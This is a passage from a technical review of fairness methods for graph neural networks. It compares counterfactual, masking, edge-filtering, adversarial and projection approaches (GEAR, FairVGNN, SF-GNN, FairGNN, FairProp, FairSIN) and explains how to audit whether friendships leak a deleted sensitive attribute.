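Changing only Ana's gender has no effect because gender is not one of the model's inputs. Any model trained without the sensitive attribute passes this test, however much it relies on proxies. The third row treats her friendships as a result of her gender. The last row is closer to the definition that Dai and colleagues use, which assigns everyone in the network to one group, then to the other, without changing the ties.

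Ma and colleagues propose a stricter standard called graph counterfactual fairness. If Zᵢ is the model's representation of person *i*, it requires

P((Zᵢ)_{S←s′} | X, A) = P((Zᵢ)_{S←s″} | X, A)

for every two ways, s′ and s″, of assigning sensitive attributes to everyone in the network. The subscript means that the attributes had been set to those values, with features and ties changing accordingly. Ana's representation should therefore stay the same whether the change is to her own group or to her friends' groups. The definition relies on causal assumptions: nothing else in the model causes the sensitive attribute, but the attribute can affect other features, ties and labels.

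Their method, GEAR, trains a model towards this standard in three steps:

1. For each person, select a small network of the 20 most relevant people, including the person.
2. Train a second model to rebuild these small networks from hidden numbers that contain as little information as possible about the mix of groups. Then change the sensitive attribute of the person or of their neighbours, and have this model generate the features and ties that would go with it.
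3. Train the main model to predict labels while giving each person nearly the same representation in the original network and in the altered copies.

To test the result, Ma and colleagues generated versions of each dataset in which none, half or all of the people belonged to one group, and measured how often predictions changed. The table gives the percentages. NIFTY trains on copies in which only the recorded attribute is changed.

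| Dataset | GCN | GraphSAGE | NIFTY with GraphSAGE | GEAR without altered copies | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial network | 10.1 | 17.2 | 14.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Bail | 13.2 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Credit | 4.2 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

GEAR's predictions hardly ever changed, and it was about as accurate as GraphSAGE or slightly better. But much of the improvement didn't come from the altered copies, since GEAR did far better than GraphSAGE even without them. The test also covers very few of the possible cases, because even 20 people can be assigned a binary attribute in more than a million ways.

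The larger problem is that nobody knows the true counterfactuals for Bail and Credit. Ma and colleagues used a simple causal model that shifts each feature by the difference between the group averages and then generates new ties based on similarity and group. They assume that the sensitive attribute has no causes of its own. If so, predictions that don't change with the attribute should be distributed the same way in both groups. Yet on Credit, GEAR had a parity gap of 10.4 points, almost the same as the GCN's 10.8, which suggests that the counterfactuals leave out much of what distinguishes the age groups in the real data.

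The experiments also provide little evidence about friendship, since ties in Bail and Credit join similar records. In the artificial network, 58% of ties were within groups, compared with 52% expected by chance, so changing someone's group would hardly change whom they know. In all three datasets, the models received the sensitive attribute as a feature, so the results don't show what happens when it is deleted.

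*Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual* (2023) avoids modelling how ties form. It searches the data for real people with the same label as Ana, a different sensitive attribute and otherwise similar representations, rather than generating an imaginary version of her. The matches are realistic because they are real people, but they may not be close. In a strongly homophilic network, few men have friends like Ana's, so the best match may differ from her in ways unrelated to gender.

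### Ties that carry two kinds of information

Label homophily is the share of edges that join two people with the same label. It makes a network useful for prediction. If people who repay their loans tend to know one another, a friend's repayment is evidence that Ana will repay hers. The same friendship may also reveal her gender. Kariotakis and Konar point out that correcting a network for the sensitive attribute therefore also disturbs the information needed for the task.

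How much is lost depends on how closely the label and the group are related. Each network below has 100 ties, two equally large groups and two equally common labels. Label homophily and sensitive homophily both start at 80%. Deleting three quarters of the same-group ties at random reduces sensitive homophily to 50%, the level expected by chance.

| Relation between label and group | Same label, same group | Same label, different group | Different label, same group | Different label, different group | Label homophily after deletion |
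|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Partly related | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 65% |
| Identical | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 50% |

In the first network, the deletion removes group information from individual ties, but each remaining tie is no less informative about the label. In the last, everyone in one group has a positive label and everyone in the other has a negative one, so the deletion makes the ties useless for predicting either group or label. The Pokec data are close to the first case because region hardly predicts field of work, and the Sport data are close to the last because league and race nearly coincide.

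Even the first network loses 60 of its 100 ties. Someone with 20 friends would have about eight left, which makes any average over them noisier. And ties can still reveal gender when sensitive homophily is at its chance level, as in the college networks.

Adding ties between groups avoids the loss, but *FairSample* (2024), which does this, warns that the new ties may add noise and reduce accuracy.

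A table column, like an edge, often carries both sensitive and useful information. Income, for example, may indicate both gender and the ability to repay. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) criticises both masking features and dropping edges for discarding information that the model needs. The difference between tables and graphs is therefore one of degree, but the problem is harder on graphs. A lender can subtract the average for each gender from income and keep the differences within each gender, but a friendship has no such number to adjust. Deleting or weakening a friendship also affects two people, along with anyone whose information passes through it.

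### Unusual neighbourhoods

An average over the whole network can hide large differences between people. Suppose everyone has 20 friends and sensitive homophily is 80%. Everyone might have 16 friends from their own group, or four fifths of people might have 19 and the rest only four. In the second case, averaging over friends would often misclassify the people with only four.

*On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022) found that connected users in the Pokec social network generally tend to share both label and sensitive attribute, but that individual neighbourhoods deviate widely from this pattern, even when they include friends of friends.

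Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness* that fairness should be measured around each person, because that is where a GNN gets its information. Under their exact definition, a neighbourhood is fair if it contains the same number of people from every group. A relaxed version requires only that the person's own group be as common as the largest other group, so guessing the person's group from the majority succeeds at most half the time. In Cora, about 90% of neighbourhoods had the lowest possible fairness score because all the neighbours shared one attribute value.

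That figure describes scientific papers, not people. The exact definition also doesn't account for chance. In the Credit dataset, 91% of people are in one age group, so almost every neighbourhood would count as unfair even if ties were random.

*Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* examines what happens to people whose surroundings are unusual, using label homophily instead of sensitive homophily. Its theorem covers an extreme case in which label and group coincide for everyone in the training data. It then compares two new people who have the same label but belong to different groups. The difference between the scores that the model gives to their correct label is proportional to

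[1 + d(2hₜ − 1)] / [1 + d(2h − 1)],

where *d* is their number of friends, *h* is the network's label homophily and hₜ is the share of their own friends who have their label. With d = 20 and h = 0.8, the formula gives:

| Share of friends with the same label | Relative difference in scores |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.62 |
| 80% (typical) | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.08 |
| 20% | −0.85 |

The paper's formula shows that the difference almost disappears for people with evenly mixed friends and then reverses, so the paper's conclusion that it grows as people's surroundings become less typical is too simple. Each group has the advantage in some parts of the network, and these advantages can cancel out, making the overall parity gap look small.

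The researchers tested seven GNNs on three networks. For each network, they compared results on an ordinary test set with results on one made up mostly of people whose local label homophily was rare in the training data. They subtracted an MLP's parity gap from each GNN's to isolate the effect of the graph. On average, this difference rose by 8.6 points on Tolokers, a network of online crowdworkers, and by 13.6 on Pokec, but fell by 3.4 on Penn94. The increases were larger where the test set was less like the training data, although three networks are too few to establish a pattern.

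On Pokec, where the sensitive attribute was gender, the GCN's predictions were still fairer than the MLP's. Its parity gap was 34 points smaller in the ordinary test, but only 22 points smaller in the test on people in unusual surroundings.

Averages hide small groups in tables too. A model can work for women overall and for older people overall but still fail for older women. On a graph, the people at risk may have nothing in common except the kind of friends they have, which no column records. An auditor has to calculate this from the ties, and calculating sensitive homophily (the share of a person's friends who have the same sensitive attribute) also requires knowing the friends' sensitive attributes.

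### Predictions about pairs

When a model predicts ties, each prediction concerns two people. Fairness is usually measured by the gap between predictions for same-group and mixed pairs, but *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (Mattos, Lina and Silva, 2025) shows that this measure can miss large differences between groups. Suppose a model suggests 30% of possible ties between men, 10% of those between women and 20% of those between a man and a woman. With equal numbers of men and women, the average for same-gender pairs is also 20%, so the gap is zero even though the model is three times as likely to connect two men as two women.

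When a model predicts links between people, a fairness check has to compare its predictions across pairs of groups. Two groups make three kinds of pair, and ten groups make 55. A table with one prediction per person has no equivalent. On a professional network, unequal link predictions could give men more contacts and more job leads.

The order of suggestions matters too. Imagine a list of ten pairs: five of two men, three of two women and two mixed. If the mixed pairs come last, a user who looks only at the first eight suggestions never sees one. The measure that Mattos and colleagues recommend accounts for both problems:

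NDKL = (1/Z) Σₖ D_KL(π̂ₖ ‖ π) / log₂(k + 1).

Here π̂ₖ contains the share of each kind of pair among the first *k* suggestions, and π contains the target shares. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far apart they are. The logarithm gives more weight to the top of the list, and *Z* puts the result on a standard scale. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, a study that set out to reproduce this work, confirmed that the usual measure can hide differences between kinds of pair.

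The target shares come from the existing network, which is a questionable standard. If 95% of ties join people from the same region, a list of suggestions gets a perfect score when 95% of them do too. The measure detects suggestions that distort the existing pattern, but not ones that preserve segregation.

Two networks with the same homophily can still differ in how easy they are to treat fairly. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026) held homophily constant and found that the fairness of predicted ties depended on other aspects of a network's structure.

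### How recommended ties change a network

Large platforms say they recommend people based on shared connections and common interests, according to *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (2026). When users accept these suggestions, the new ties become data for the next round of recommendations.

Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) simulated this process in *Link recommendations*. They generated networks of 1,000 people, 30% of whom belonged to a minority, and varied how strongly each group preferred its own members. In each of 30 rounds, an algorithm recommended one new person for each person to follow. Everyone accepted and dropped one existing tie at random. The five algorithms used only the ties, with no information about groups.

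Three of the algorithms behaved alike. Personalised PageRank recommends people whom random walks from the user often reach, Who-to-follow is based on a system developed at Twitter, and the two-hop method recommends friends of friends. Of the other two, one recommends people who follow the same accounts and one uses Node2Vec representations. A group's visibility is its share of the 100 people with the highest PageRank. The first column gives the strength of each group's preference for its own members, from 0 to 1.

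| Minority / majority preference | PageRank, Who-to-follow, two-hop | Same accounts, Node2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.8 | More ties within the majority; minority less visible | More ties within the minority |
| 0.9 / 0.7 | More ties within the minority; minority can become more visible | More ties within the minority |
| 0.2 / 0.2 | More ties within the minority, but minority less visible | Majority becomes the more inward-looking group; minority less visible |

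The same algorithm can therefore increase or reduce a minority's visibility, depending on the network's initial structure. More ties within the minority don't guarantee it more visibility. Every algorithm except Node2Vec also directed more followers to people who were already popular.

Ferrara and colleagues did not test their results on real data. Their simulation probably exaggerates the speed of change, because real users ignore most suggestions. In the simulation, a person with 30 ties, about the average, would lose over 60% of their original ties in 30 rounds.

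Recommending friends of friends does not necessarily increase segregation. *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (2022) proves that connecting two people who share a friend makes a homophilic network more integrated, though less so than adding a tie at random. With two equal groups and the same preferences for everyone, if 80% of existing ties are within a group, 68% of ties between friends of friends would be too, compared with 50% of random ties. The algorithms in the simulation may do worse because they recommend only the highest-ranked candidate, often a popular member of the majority.

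The timing of recommendations may also matter. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025), recommending content early amplified homophily because users met similar people before forming other ties. Recommendations that started later tended to preserve existing connections between clusters.

A homophily figure reacts slowly to such changes because it counts old ties along with new ones. Suppose 60% of the first 1,000 interactions on a platform are within groups, and a new algorithm then raises the rate to 90%. After another 100 interactions, the figure is still only 63%. *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (Perez, Romero and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of the current rate. Its model gives each pair of groups a baseline rate of interaction, plus an extra amount that rises after each interaction and then fades.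 The baseline represents people's own tendencies, and the extra amount represents reinforcement by the network and its algorithms. In simulations, this measure responded immediately when the reinforcement changed, while the cumulative figure lagged behind.

Feedback also affects models trained on tables. A lender sees repayment records only for the people it approves, so its past decisions shape its future training data. On a social network, when someone accepts a friend suggestion, the new connection also changes the input to later predictions about both people and their friends, including friends who never accepted a suggestion.

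## Which interventions stop the leak, and what do they cost?

Several methods sharply reduce the parity gap while losing little accuracy, at least in their designers' own experiments. Whether they stop the leak is less clear, because researchers mostly report accuracy and gaps in outcomes without training a new probe on the finished model. Some of the improvement comes from penalising unequal predictions directly, which would work much the same way without a graph.

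### Masking features

Wang and colleagues designed FairVGNN to mask features according to what they reveal after averaging over neighbours. It works in five steps:

1. Give each feature a probability of staying in the data. In each round of training, use these probabilities to draw ten sets of masks, which set the masked features to zero for everyone.
2. Run a GNN on the masked features and the full network.
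3. Train a discriminator, a probe that learns alongside the model, to predict the sensitive attribute from the GNN's representations.
4. Adjust the probabilities to confuse the discriminator, while training a classifier to predict the label.
5. Limit the weight that the GNN's first layer can give each feature, with tighter limits for features that are more likely to be masked.

In step 4, the masks minimise

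E[(d(h) − 0.5)²] + α‖m − 1‖².

Here d(h) is the discriminator's estimated probability that someone with representation *h* belongs to group 1, and *m* lists the masks, with a 1 for each feature that is kept. The first term is smallest when the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everyone. The second term discourages unnecessary masking. In step 5, a feature that is kept with probability *p* can have a weight of at most ε*p* in absolute value, so with ε = 0.1 and p = 0.3 the weight must be between −0.03 and 0.03.

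| Dataset | Accuracy, GCN → FairVGNN (%) | Parity gap, GCN → FairVGNN |
|---|---|---|
| German | 73.4 → 70.2 | 35.2 → 1.7 |
| Credit | 73.7 → 78.0 | 12.9 → 5.0 |
| Bail | 84.6 → 84.7 | 7.4 → 6.5 |

The smaller gaps between groups on German and Credit are less impressive because the gap shrinks automatically when nearly everyone gets the same label. The reported accuracy and F1 scores imply that FairVGNN gave about 97% of German clients the common label, compared with 81% for the GCN. On Credit, the share rose from about 68% to 92%. FairVGNN still ranked German clients almost as well as the GCN (AUC 72.4% against 74.1%), so a bank that chose a stricter cutoff might find a much larger gap.

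On Bail, the parity gap fell by less than a point. The most convincing result is for GraphSAGE on Credit, where the gap fell from 15.7 to 4.9 points. Accuracy there rose from 75.3% to 79.9%, above the 78% from giving everyone the same label.

On German, most of the improvement remained when Wang and colleagues removed both the masks and the weight limits. The gap was 7.7 points, compared with 35.2 for the GCN. The main fairness measure left in that version was training against the discriminator. On Credit, the same version had a gap of 11.9 points, barely better than the GCN, so the masks and limits mattered there.

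Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the masked data may still contain sensitive information, because training two networks against each other is unstable. FairVGNN also leaves every tie in place, so it relies on the discriminator to detect proxies that arise from combinations of features and ties. The weight limits apply only to the first layer, so a later layer can still magnify a small difference between the groups.

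### Weakening ties within groups

SF-GNN, from Lu and colleagues, weakens same-group ties at hubs and in triangles. During training, it drops each of these ties with a probability of 10% to 30% and multiplies the weight of those that remain by 0.7 to 0.9. The model minimises

L_CE + λ|p̄₀ − p̄₁|,

where L_CE is the ordinary classification loss and p̄₀ and p̄₁ are the two groups' average predicted probabilities of a positive label. The weight λ on the fairness penalty rises gradually over the first 100 passes through the data, so that the model can start learning the task first.

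A filter this mild cannot hide much in a strongly homophilic network. If 95% of ties are within groups and the filter affects all of them, same-group ties would still supply about 90% of the total weight, even at the strongest settings. In the earlier example about hours of sport, the filter would lower the accuracy of guessing gender only from 84% to about 78%.

Stronger filtering might not solve the problem. If the filter removed every same-group tie, all of a person's remaining friends would be in the other group, so anyone who knew the friends' groups could infer the person's own group with certainty. Reducing homophily to the level expected by chance avoids this, but leaves monophily. If the filter cut the weight of every same-group tie to 0.64 in the earlier 90/10 example, women would still account for 93% of the weighted ties of a man who prefers female friends, and 85% for a woman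 with the same preference. Their friends' gender would still be easy to guess.

Lu and colleagues removed the penalty and the filter one at a time to test how much each contributes. The table shows the parity gap in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Full SF-GNN | Without the penalty | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 2.29 | 6.54 | 9.20 |
| German | 3.12 | 4.47 | 1.74 |
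| Credit | 1.48 | 8.91 | 1.06 |
| Income | 3.38 | 21.84 | 2.88 |
| Pokec-n | 1.11 | 0.57 | 1.42 |

On Income and Credit, the penalty produced almost all of the reduction in the gap, and the gap was slightly smaller without the filter. The filter clearly helped only on NBA, where the results are erratic. For example, applying the penalty at full strength from the start of training produced a gap of 14.05 points, more than twice the gap with no penalty.

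The penalty lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on Income but did not lower it on Credit. Parity also did not guarantee equal opportunity. SF-GNN had a larger opportunity gap than an ordinary GCN on German (6.4 points against 4.2) and on Pokec-n (3.3 against 2.8).

### Training against a probe

Dai and Wang tried to remove the sensitive attribute from the representations themselves. Their method, FairGNN, trains three networks together:

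- A GNN computes representations and predicts the label.
- An estimator, a separate GCN, learns from the few people whose sensitive attribute is known and guesses it for everyone else.
- An adversary tries to predict the known or estimated attribute from the GNN's representations.

The combined objective is

min over the GNN and estimator, max over the adversary: L_C + L_E + αL_R − βL_A.

L_C, L_E and L_A are the prediction losses of the GNN, the estimator and the adversary. The adversary is trained to minimise L_A, while the GNN is trained to maximise it without losing too much accuracy on the label. This is called a min-max objective.

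The remaining term, L_R, is the absolute covariance between the estimated attribute and the prediction. With two groups, it equals c(1−c) times the gap between their average predictions, where *c* is one group's share of the population. FairGNN therefore includes essentially the same penalty as SF-GNN, but applies it to estimated groups.

Dai and Wang prove that mistakes by the estimator need not prevent parity. Suppose 80% of the people it assigns to region A really live there, and so do 30% of those it assigns to region B. Let P_A and P_B be the distributions of representations among the people who actually live in each region. If the best possible adversary can't tell the estimated groups apart, then

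0.8P_A + 0.2P_B = 0.3P_A + 0.7P_B,

which is true only if P_A = P_B. Any classifier that uses these representations then has a parity gap of zero.

The proof assumes that, among people from the same region, the estimator's mistakes are unrelated to the representations. Dai and Wang consider this reasonable because the estimator and the GNN share no weights. But both networks use the same features and connections. If someone from region A has friends who mostly live in region B, the estimator is likely to assign that person to B by mistake, and the GNN is likely to give them a representation similar to those of people in B. The proof then doesn't apply, and some of the gap may remain.

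In experiments, FairGNN nearly eliminated the gaps. On Pokec-z, the parity gap fell from 9.9 points to 0.9, while accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 70.0%. On NBA, the parity gap fell from 7.9 points to 1.0 and the opportunity gap from 17.8 to 1.2, again with almost no loss of accuracy. The adversary and the covariance penalty each reduced the parity gap on Pokec-z, but using both reduced it much more than using either alone.

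The estimator mattered too, though it didn't have to be very accurate. Replacing it with an MLP, which ignores connections, lowered the AUC for predicting region from 0.80 to 0.69 but only slightly widened the parity gap.

### Why defeating one probe is not enough

Like any probe, an adversary can miss information that a better one would find. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers against an adversary until the adversary did no better than chance. A new classifier, trained afterwards on the same representations, predicted the writers' demographic attributes substantially better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg found this across several tasks and datasets, and warned against relying on adversarial training to remove sensitive information.

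*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a logistic regression trained after adversarial training still recovered considerable information about the attributes that the models were supposed to hide. Stronger adversarial training usually reduced this information but did not eliminate it. The paper suggests two causes, adversaries that are too simple and attributes that are correlated with the prediction target. A third possible cause is that the adversary is trained on representations that keep changing, while a new probe is trained on the finished ones.

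FairGNN uses an especially simple, linear adversary. If it is a logistic regression and the two groups have the same average representation, the most accurate probabilities it can give are the same for everyone. In the earlier example where both groups had an average score of 1 but only one group's scores varied, this adversary would learn nothing, but a probe that could separate middling scores from extreme ones would identify everyone's group.

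### Making the group averages equal

FairProp, from Kariotakis and Konar, equalises the groups' average representations by calculation, with no adversary. An MLP first turns each person's own features into an initial representation, H⁰. FairProp then repeats two operations ten times:

1. Average over neighbours while keeping some of the initial representation: H ← (1−γ)ÃH + γH⁰, where γ is usually 0.1.
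2. Shift each person's representation by the difference between the overall average and their own group's average: hᵢ ← hᵢ + h̄ − h̄ₛ.

Without the second operation, this is APPNP, an existing type of GNN.

Suppose one number in the representation averages 2 for women and 6 for men, and there are equally many women and men. The overall average is 4, so FairProp adds 2 to every woman's value and subtracts 2 from every man's. This is a projection, meaning that of all the ways to make the averages equal, it has the smallest sum of squared changes.

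A single shift at the end would also make the averages equal, but it would move everyone in a group by the same amount, and it would move a small group much further than a large one. If women were 10% of the population in this example, the overall average would be 5.6, so each woman's value would rise by 3.6 and each man's would fall by 0.4. Kariotakis and Konar argue that the minority would therefore bear most of the loss in accuracy.

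When the shift is applied in every round, averaging over neighbours spreads the corrections through the network, so people with many neighbours in the other group move less than people surrounded by their own group. The repeated steps converge to the best compromise between similarity to neighbours and closeness to H⁰ that keeps the group averages equal.

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Accuracy, APPNP → FairProp (%) | Parity gap, APPNP → FairProp |
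|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Age | 80.9 → 80.8 | 3.5 → 0.4 |
| Recidivism | Race | 67.1 → 66.8 | 18.4 → 3.5 |
| Pokec-z | Gender | 67.6 → 67.2 | 5.2 → 0.7 |
| Pokec-n | Gender | 67.7 → 67.3 | 6.6 → 0.2 |

Accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points on any of the four datasets. The loss was larger when the model predicted German clients' credit scores, where the average error rose by 19%. Allowing the group averages to differ slightly recovered less than half of that loss. The recidivism data here cover 6,172 defendants and are not the Bail dataset used in other studies.

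Equal averages can still leave the groups completely distinguishable. In the earlier example, 60% of women and 40% of men list a hobby, and the feature is 1 for people who list it and 0 for everyone else. The projection subtracts 0.1 from every woman's value and adds 0.1 to every man's, so both groups average 0.5. Women then have values of −0.1 or 0.9, and men have 0.1 or 1.1, so the exact value reveals everyone's gender, which the original feature did not. A classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 still gives a positive prediction to 60% of women and 40% of men. Real representations are less tidy because they average over neighbours, but the spread within each group can still carry information about gender after the averages match.

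Kariotakis and Konar also tried reducing the spread with an extra penalty. When they used it to predict ties, the gap reached zero only when the penalty was so strong that the predictions became nearly useless. All the representations had shrunk towards a single point, which removed information about the task as well as the groups.

### Adding information from the other group

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FairSIN*, object that masking features and dropping ties throws away useful information. Their method instead adds to each person's features an estimate of the average features of their neighbours in the other group:

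x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + η·MLP(xᵢ).

If women average 4 hours of sport a week and men average 6, adding the other group's average to each group brings both to 10. This works only when the strength η, which multiplies the added average, is 1. At η = 2, women average 4 + 12 = 16 and men average 6 + 8 = 14, so the groups differ again, but women now have the higher average.

The method needs an estimate because many people have no neighbours in the other group, including 46,134 of the 66,569 users in Pokec-n. Yang and colleagues train the MLP on people who do have such neighbours and apply it to everyone. The simplest version changes the features once before training. The full version repeats the correction at every layer of the GNN and also trains against a discriminator.

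The MLP receives a person's features but not their group. If hours of sport are the only feature and identify gender just 60% of the time, the MLP can't reliably infer which group's average to add. Its estimate will be close to 5 for nearly everyone, and adding 5 to everyone doesn't hide the difference between the groups. The correction should work better when many features together reveal a person's group.

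Even then, the new features are calculated entirely from the old ones, so unless the correction makes different records identical, a good enough probe can recover as much from the new features as from the originals. Yang and colleagues found much less leakage after the correction, but they measured it only with a linear predictor.

They report that the full method improves both accuracy and fairness. With a GCN on Pokec-n, accuracy rose from 68.55% to 69.34% and the parity gap fell from 3.75 points to 0.57. Average accuracy rose and the average gap fell in all nine combinations of three datasets and three types of GNN. However, many of the accuracy gains were smaller than the variation between runs, and the researchers could tune η, a setting the ordinary GNNs lack.

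In the later experiments by Lu and colleagues, FairSIN beat a GCN in both accuracy and parity on only one of five datasets. Fairness and accuracy can therefore improve together, but there isn't good evidence that they usually do.

With a GCN on Pokec-n, the gap was 0.57 points with both the correction and the discriminator, 2.51 without the correction, and 2.22 without the discriminator. On Pokec-z, removing the discriminator did more harm than removing the correction, so the correction was not clearly the more important of the two.

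Later methods combine several of these ideas. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* keeps each person's ties to the other group, finds counterparts in that group for the person's same-group neighbours, and adds adversarial training. *Towards Fair Graph Prompting* (2025) weakens sensitive features at the input and corrects the information people receive from neighbours at every layer.

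### Which method works best?

No experiment compares all five methods under the same conditions. Yang and colleagues tested three of them on the Pokec networks, with region as the sensitive attribute and a GCN as the underlying model.

| Method | Pokec-n, accuracy (%) | Pokec-n, parity gap | Pokec-z, accuracy (%) | Pokec-z, parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 68.55 ± 0.51 | 3.75 ± 0.94 | 66.78 ± 1.09 | 3.95 ± 1.03 |
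| FairGNN | 67.36 ± 2.06 | 3.29 ± 2.95 | 67.65 ± 1.65 | 1.87 ± 1.95 |
| FairVGNN | 66.10 ± 1.45 | 1.69 ± 0.79 | 61.64 ± 4.72 | 1.79 ± 1.22 |
| FairSIN | 69.34 ± 0.32 | 0.57 ± 0.19 | 67.76 ± 0.71 | 1.49 ± 0.74 |

FairSIN did best on Pokec-n. On Pokec-z, the differences in parity among the three fairness methods are well within the variation between runs.

Their Bail results are less useful for comparison. The figures for FairGNN and FairVGNN, including the standard deviations, exactly match those Wang and colleagues published in 2022, so they were probably copied. But the ordinary GCN was three points more accurate than in the 2022 experiments, so FairSIN may have had an advantage unrelated to its correction.

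Lu and colleagues compared a different set of methods using the same data splits. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then the parity gap in points.

| Dataset | GCN | FairGNN | FairSIN | SF-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 62.5 / 9.5 | 63.3 / 10.4 | 64.8 / 11.1 | 72.2 / 2.3 |
| German | 65.1 / 6.5 | 61.1 / 6.7 | 63.0 / 7.4 | 70.6 / 3.1 |
| Credit | 66.0 / 3.5 | 69.9 / 0.8 | 67.8 / 0.8 | 72.5 / 1.5 |
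| Income | 63.8 / 14.7 | 45.6 / 2.7 | 59.2 / 6.6 | 74.6 / 3.4 |
| Pokec-n | 84.9 / 1.6 | 85.2 / 1.7 | 85.3 / 1.6 | 91.3 / 1.1 |

SF-GNN was the most accurate of these four on every dataset, but its edge filter can't be the main reason. On NBA, it was just as accurate with the filter removed, and still almost ten points more accurate than the GCN. The rest of its design, or more careful tuning, must explain most of the difference. Lu and colleagues searched for good settings for SF-GNN but used the recommended settings for the other models where possible. The accuracy figures for Pokec-n are also much higher than those in other studies, which suggests that the prediction task was different.

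FairProp's Pokec results can't be compared with either table, because they concern gender. On Credit, Kariotakis and Konar compared FairProp with two of the other methods. FairProp had an accuracy of 80.8% and a gap of 0.4 points, FairVGNN 80.0% and 0.8, and FairGNN 79.9% and 2.9. FairProp's advantage over FairVGNN is small, and it was measured on a dataset whose ties link people with similar records.

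The same method can also perform very differently across studies. On Pokec-z, Dai and Wang reported an accuracy of 70.0% for FairGNN, with a parity gap of 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues found 67.7% and 1.9 points, and Qian and colleagues found 66.0% and 2.4 points when they re-evaluated it. In Kariotakis and Konar's experiments on gender, FairGNN's accuracy was only 53.9%, with a gap of 5.0 points. These differences are as large as most differences between methods, so a ranking from any single paper is weak evidence about which method a company should use.

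### Who has to disclose the attribute?

All five methods need some people's sensitive attributes for training, and FairProp needs them for predictions too.

| Method | Needed for training | Needed for predictions |
|---|---|---|
| FairVGNN | Attributes of people in the training data | No |
| SF-GNN | Attributes of both people in each tie | No |
| FairGNN | Attributes of a small sample | No |
| FairProp | Everyone's attributes | Yes |
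| FairSIN | Attributes of people and their neighbours | No |

(A simpler version of FairSIN, which only gives more weight to ties between groups, needs the attributes for predictions as well.)

SF-GNN's filter needs each person's group membership, so SF-GNN can make predictions without the sensitive attribute only by leaving the ties unfiltered at that stage. With FairProp, two people with identical features and friends can get different predictions because their genders differ. A lender that is not allowed to use gender in its decisions could not use FairProp, even though it is meant to make those decisions fairer.

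FairGNN requires the least disclosure, using the sensitive attributes of 200 users on each Pokec network and 50 players on NBA. On Pokec-z, its gap was already very low with 200 known users, and increasing that number to as many as 3,000 made little difference. But it achieves this by estimating the region of the other 67,000 or so users from their features and friends, so it depends on the same leak it is meant to keep out of the predictions. If friends revealed little about the attribute, FairGNN would have less information for these estimates.

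## How can the leak be tested when the attribute is missing from the data?

A company that deletes everyone's gender also loses the information it needs to check whether the deletion worked. The lender in the earlier example would still know that it approved 96 of its 200 applicants, but not whether those were 60 men and 36 women or 48 of each. It couldn't test for leakage either, because training a probe and scoring it require separate groups of people whose gender is known.

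### Asking a sample

The most reliable approach is to ask a random sample of users for the attribute and store their answers separately from the model's data. Users who already state their gender on their profiles are easier to find, but their friendships may differ from other users'.

FairGNN needed only 200 users with a known sensitive attribute for training, but measuring a gap in outcomes takes far more. With 500 women, 500 men and approval rates near 50%, the margin of error on the parity gap is about six percentage points. On networks of real ties, using the graph usually changed the gap by two points or less. Reducing the margin to two points would take nearly 5,000 people of each gender. Leakage can be detected with fewer people. If a probe correctly predicts gender for 60% of 500 test users, half of them women, its accuracy is more than four standard errors above chance.

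A sample can still miss leakage through friends' disclosures. If 1,000 of a network's million users state their gender, few people have a friend in the sample, so a majority vote among friends fails for nearly everyone. Someone who knew the gender of half the users might do much better. To test for this, an auditor also has to ask the friends of some sampled users.

### Choosing inputs, probes and a baseline

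The auditor should train probes on several inputs, using the same labelled people each time, because testing the model's representations alone would not show where a leak comes from.

| Input to the probe | What a score above chance indicates |
|---|---|
| Features alone | People's own records contain proxies |
| Ties alone | The pattern of connections reveals the attribute |
| Features and ties | The data reveal the attribute, perhaps through proxies that only averaging creates |
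| The model's representations | The attribute is recoverable inside the model |
| The model's predictions | Anyone who sees the decisions can partly infer the attribute |

If features and ties together predict the attribute clearly better than either alone, combining them adds to the leak. To test ties alone, the auditor can use LINK or a GNN that receives the same feature values for everyone.

The auditor should test each input with probes of several strengths, such as logistic regression, a method based on decision trees and a small neural network, because a stronger probe may succeed where a weaker one fails. The auditor should choose the best probe on a validation set, then score it on people who weren't used to train or choose it. Otherwise, trying many probes will eventually produce a good score by luck.

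The auditor should score the probes by balanced accuracy, where guessing at random always gives 50% on average. To see how high luck can push the score, the auditor can shuffle the known attributes among the labelled people and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of probe, a hundred times or more. If the leak is real, the score with the unshuffled attributes should be higher than nearly all the shuffled scores.

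### Keeping friends out of the test

On a graph, a random split between training and test data can make a harmless representation look like a serious leak. Suppose everyone belongs to a circle of 20 people of the same gender who all know one another and nobody else, and the only feature is a random number unrelated to gender. After one round of averaging, everyone in a circle has the same value.

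If the auditor splits people at random, about half of Ana's circle ends up in the training data. A probe that copies the gender of the people whose values are closest to Ana's will copy it from her friends, so it is right almost every time. If the auditor puts each circle entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, the probe is right only half the time. Shuffling the attributes would not expose the problem, because it also destroys the similarity between friends that the probe relies on.

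Both results are correct. The high score measures the risk to Ana when her friends disclose their gender, while the 50% score measures what someone could infer after learning only from strangers. The second is closer to what happens when a company has deleted the attribute for everyone.

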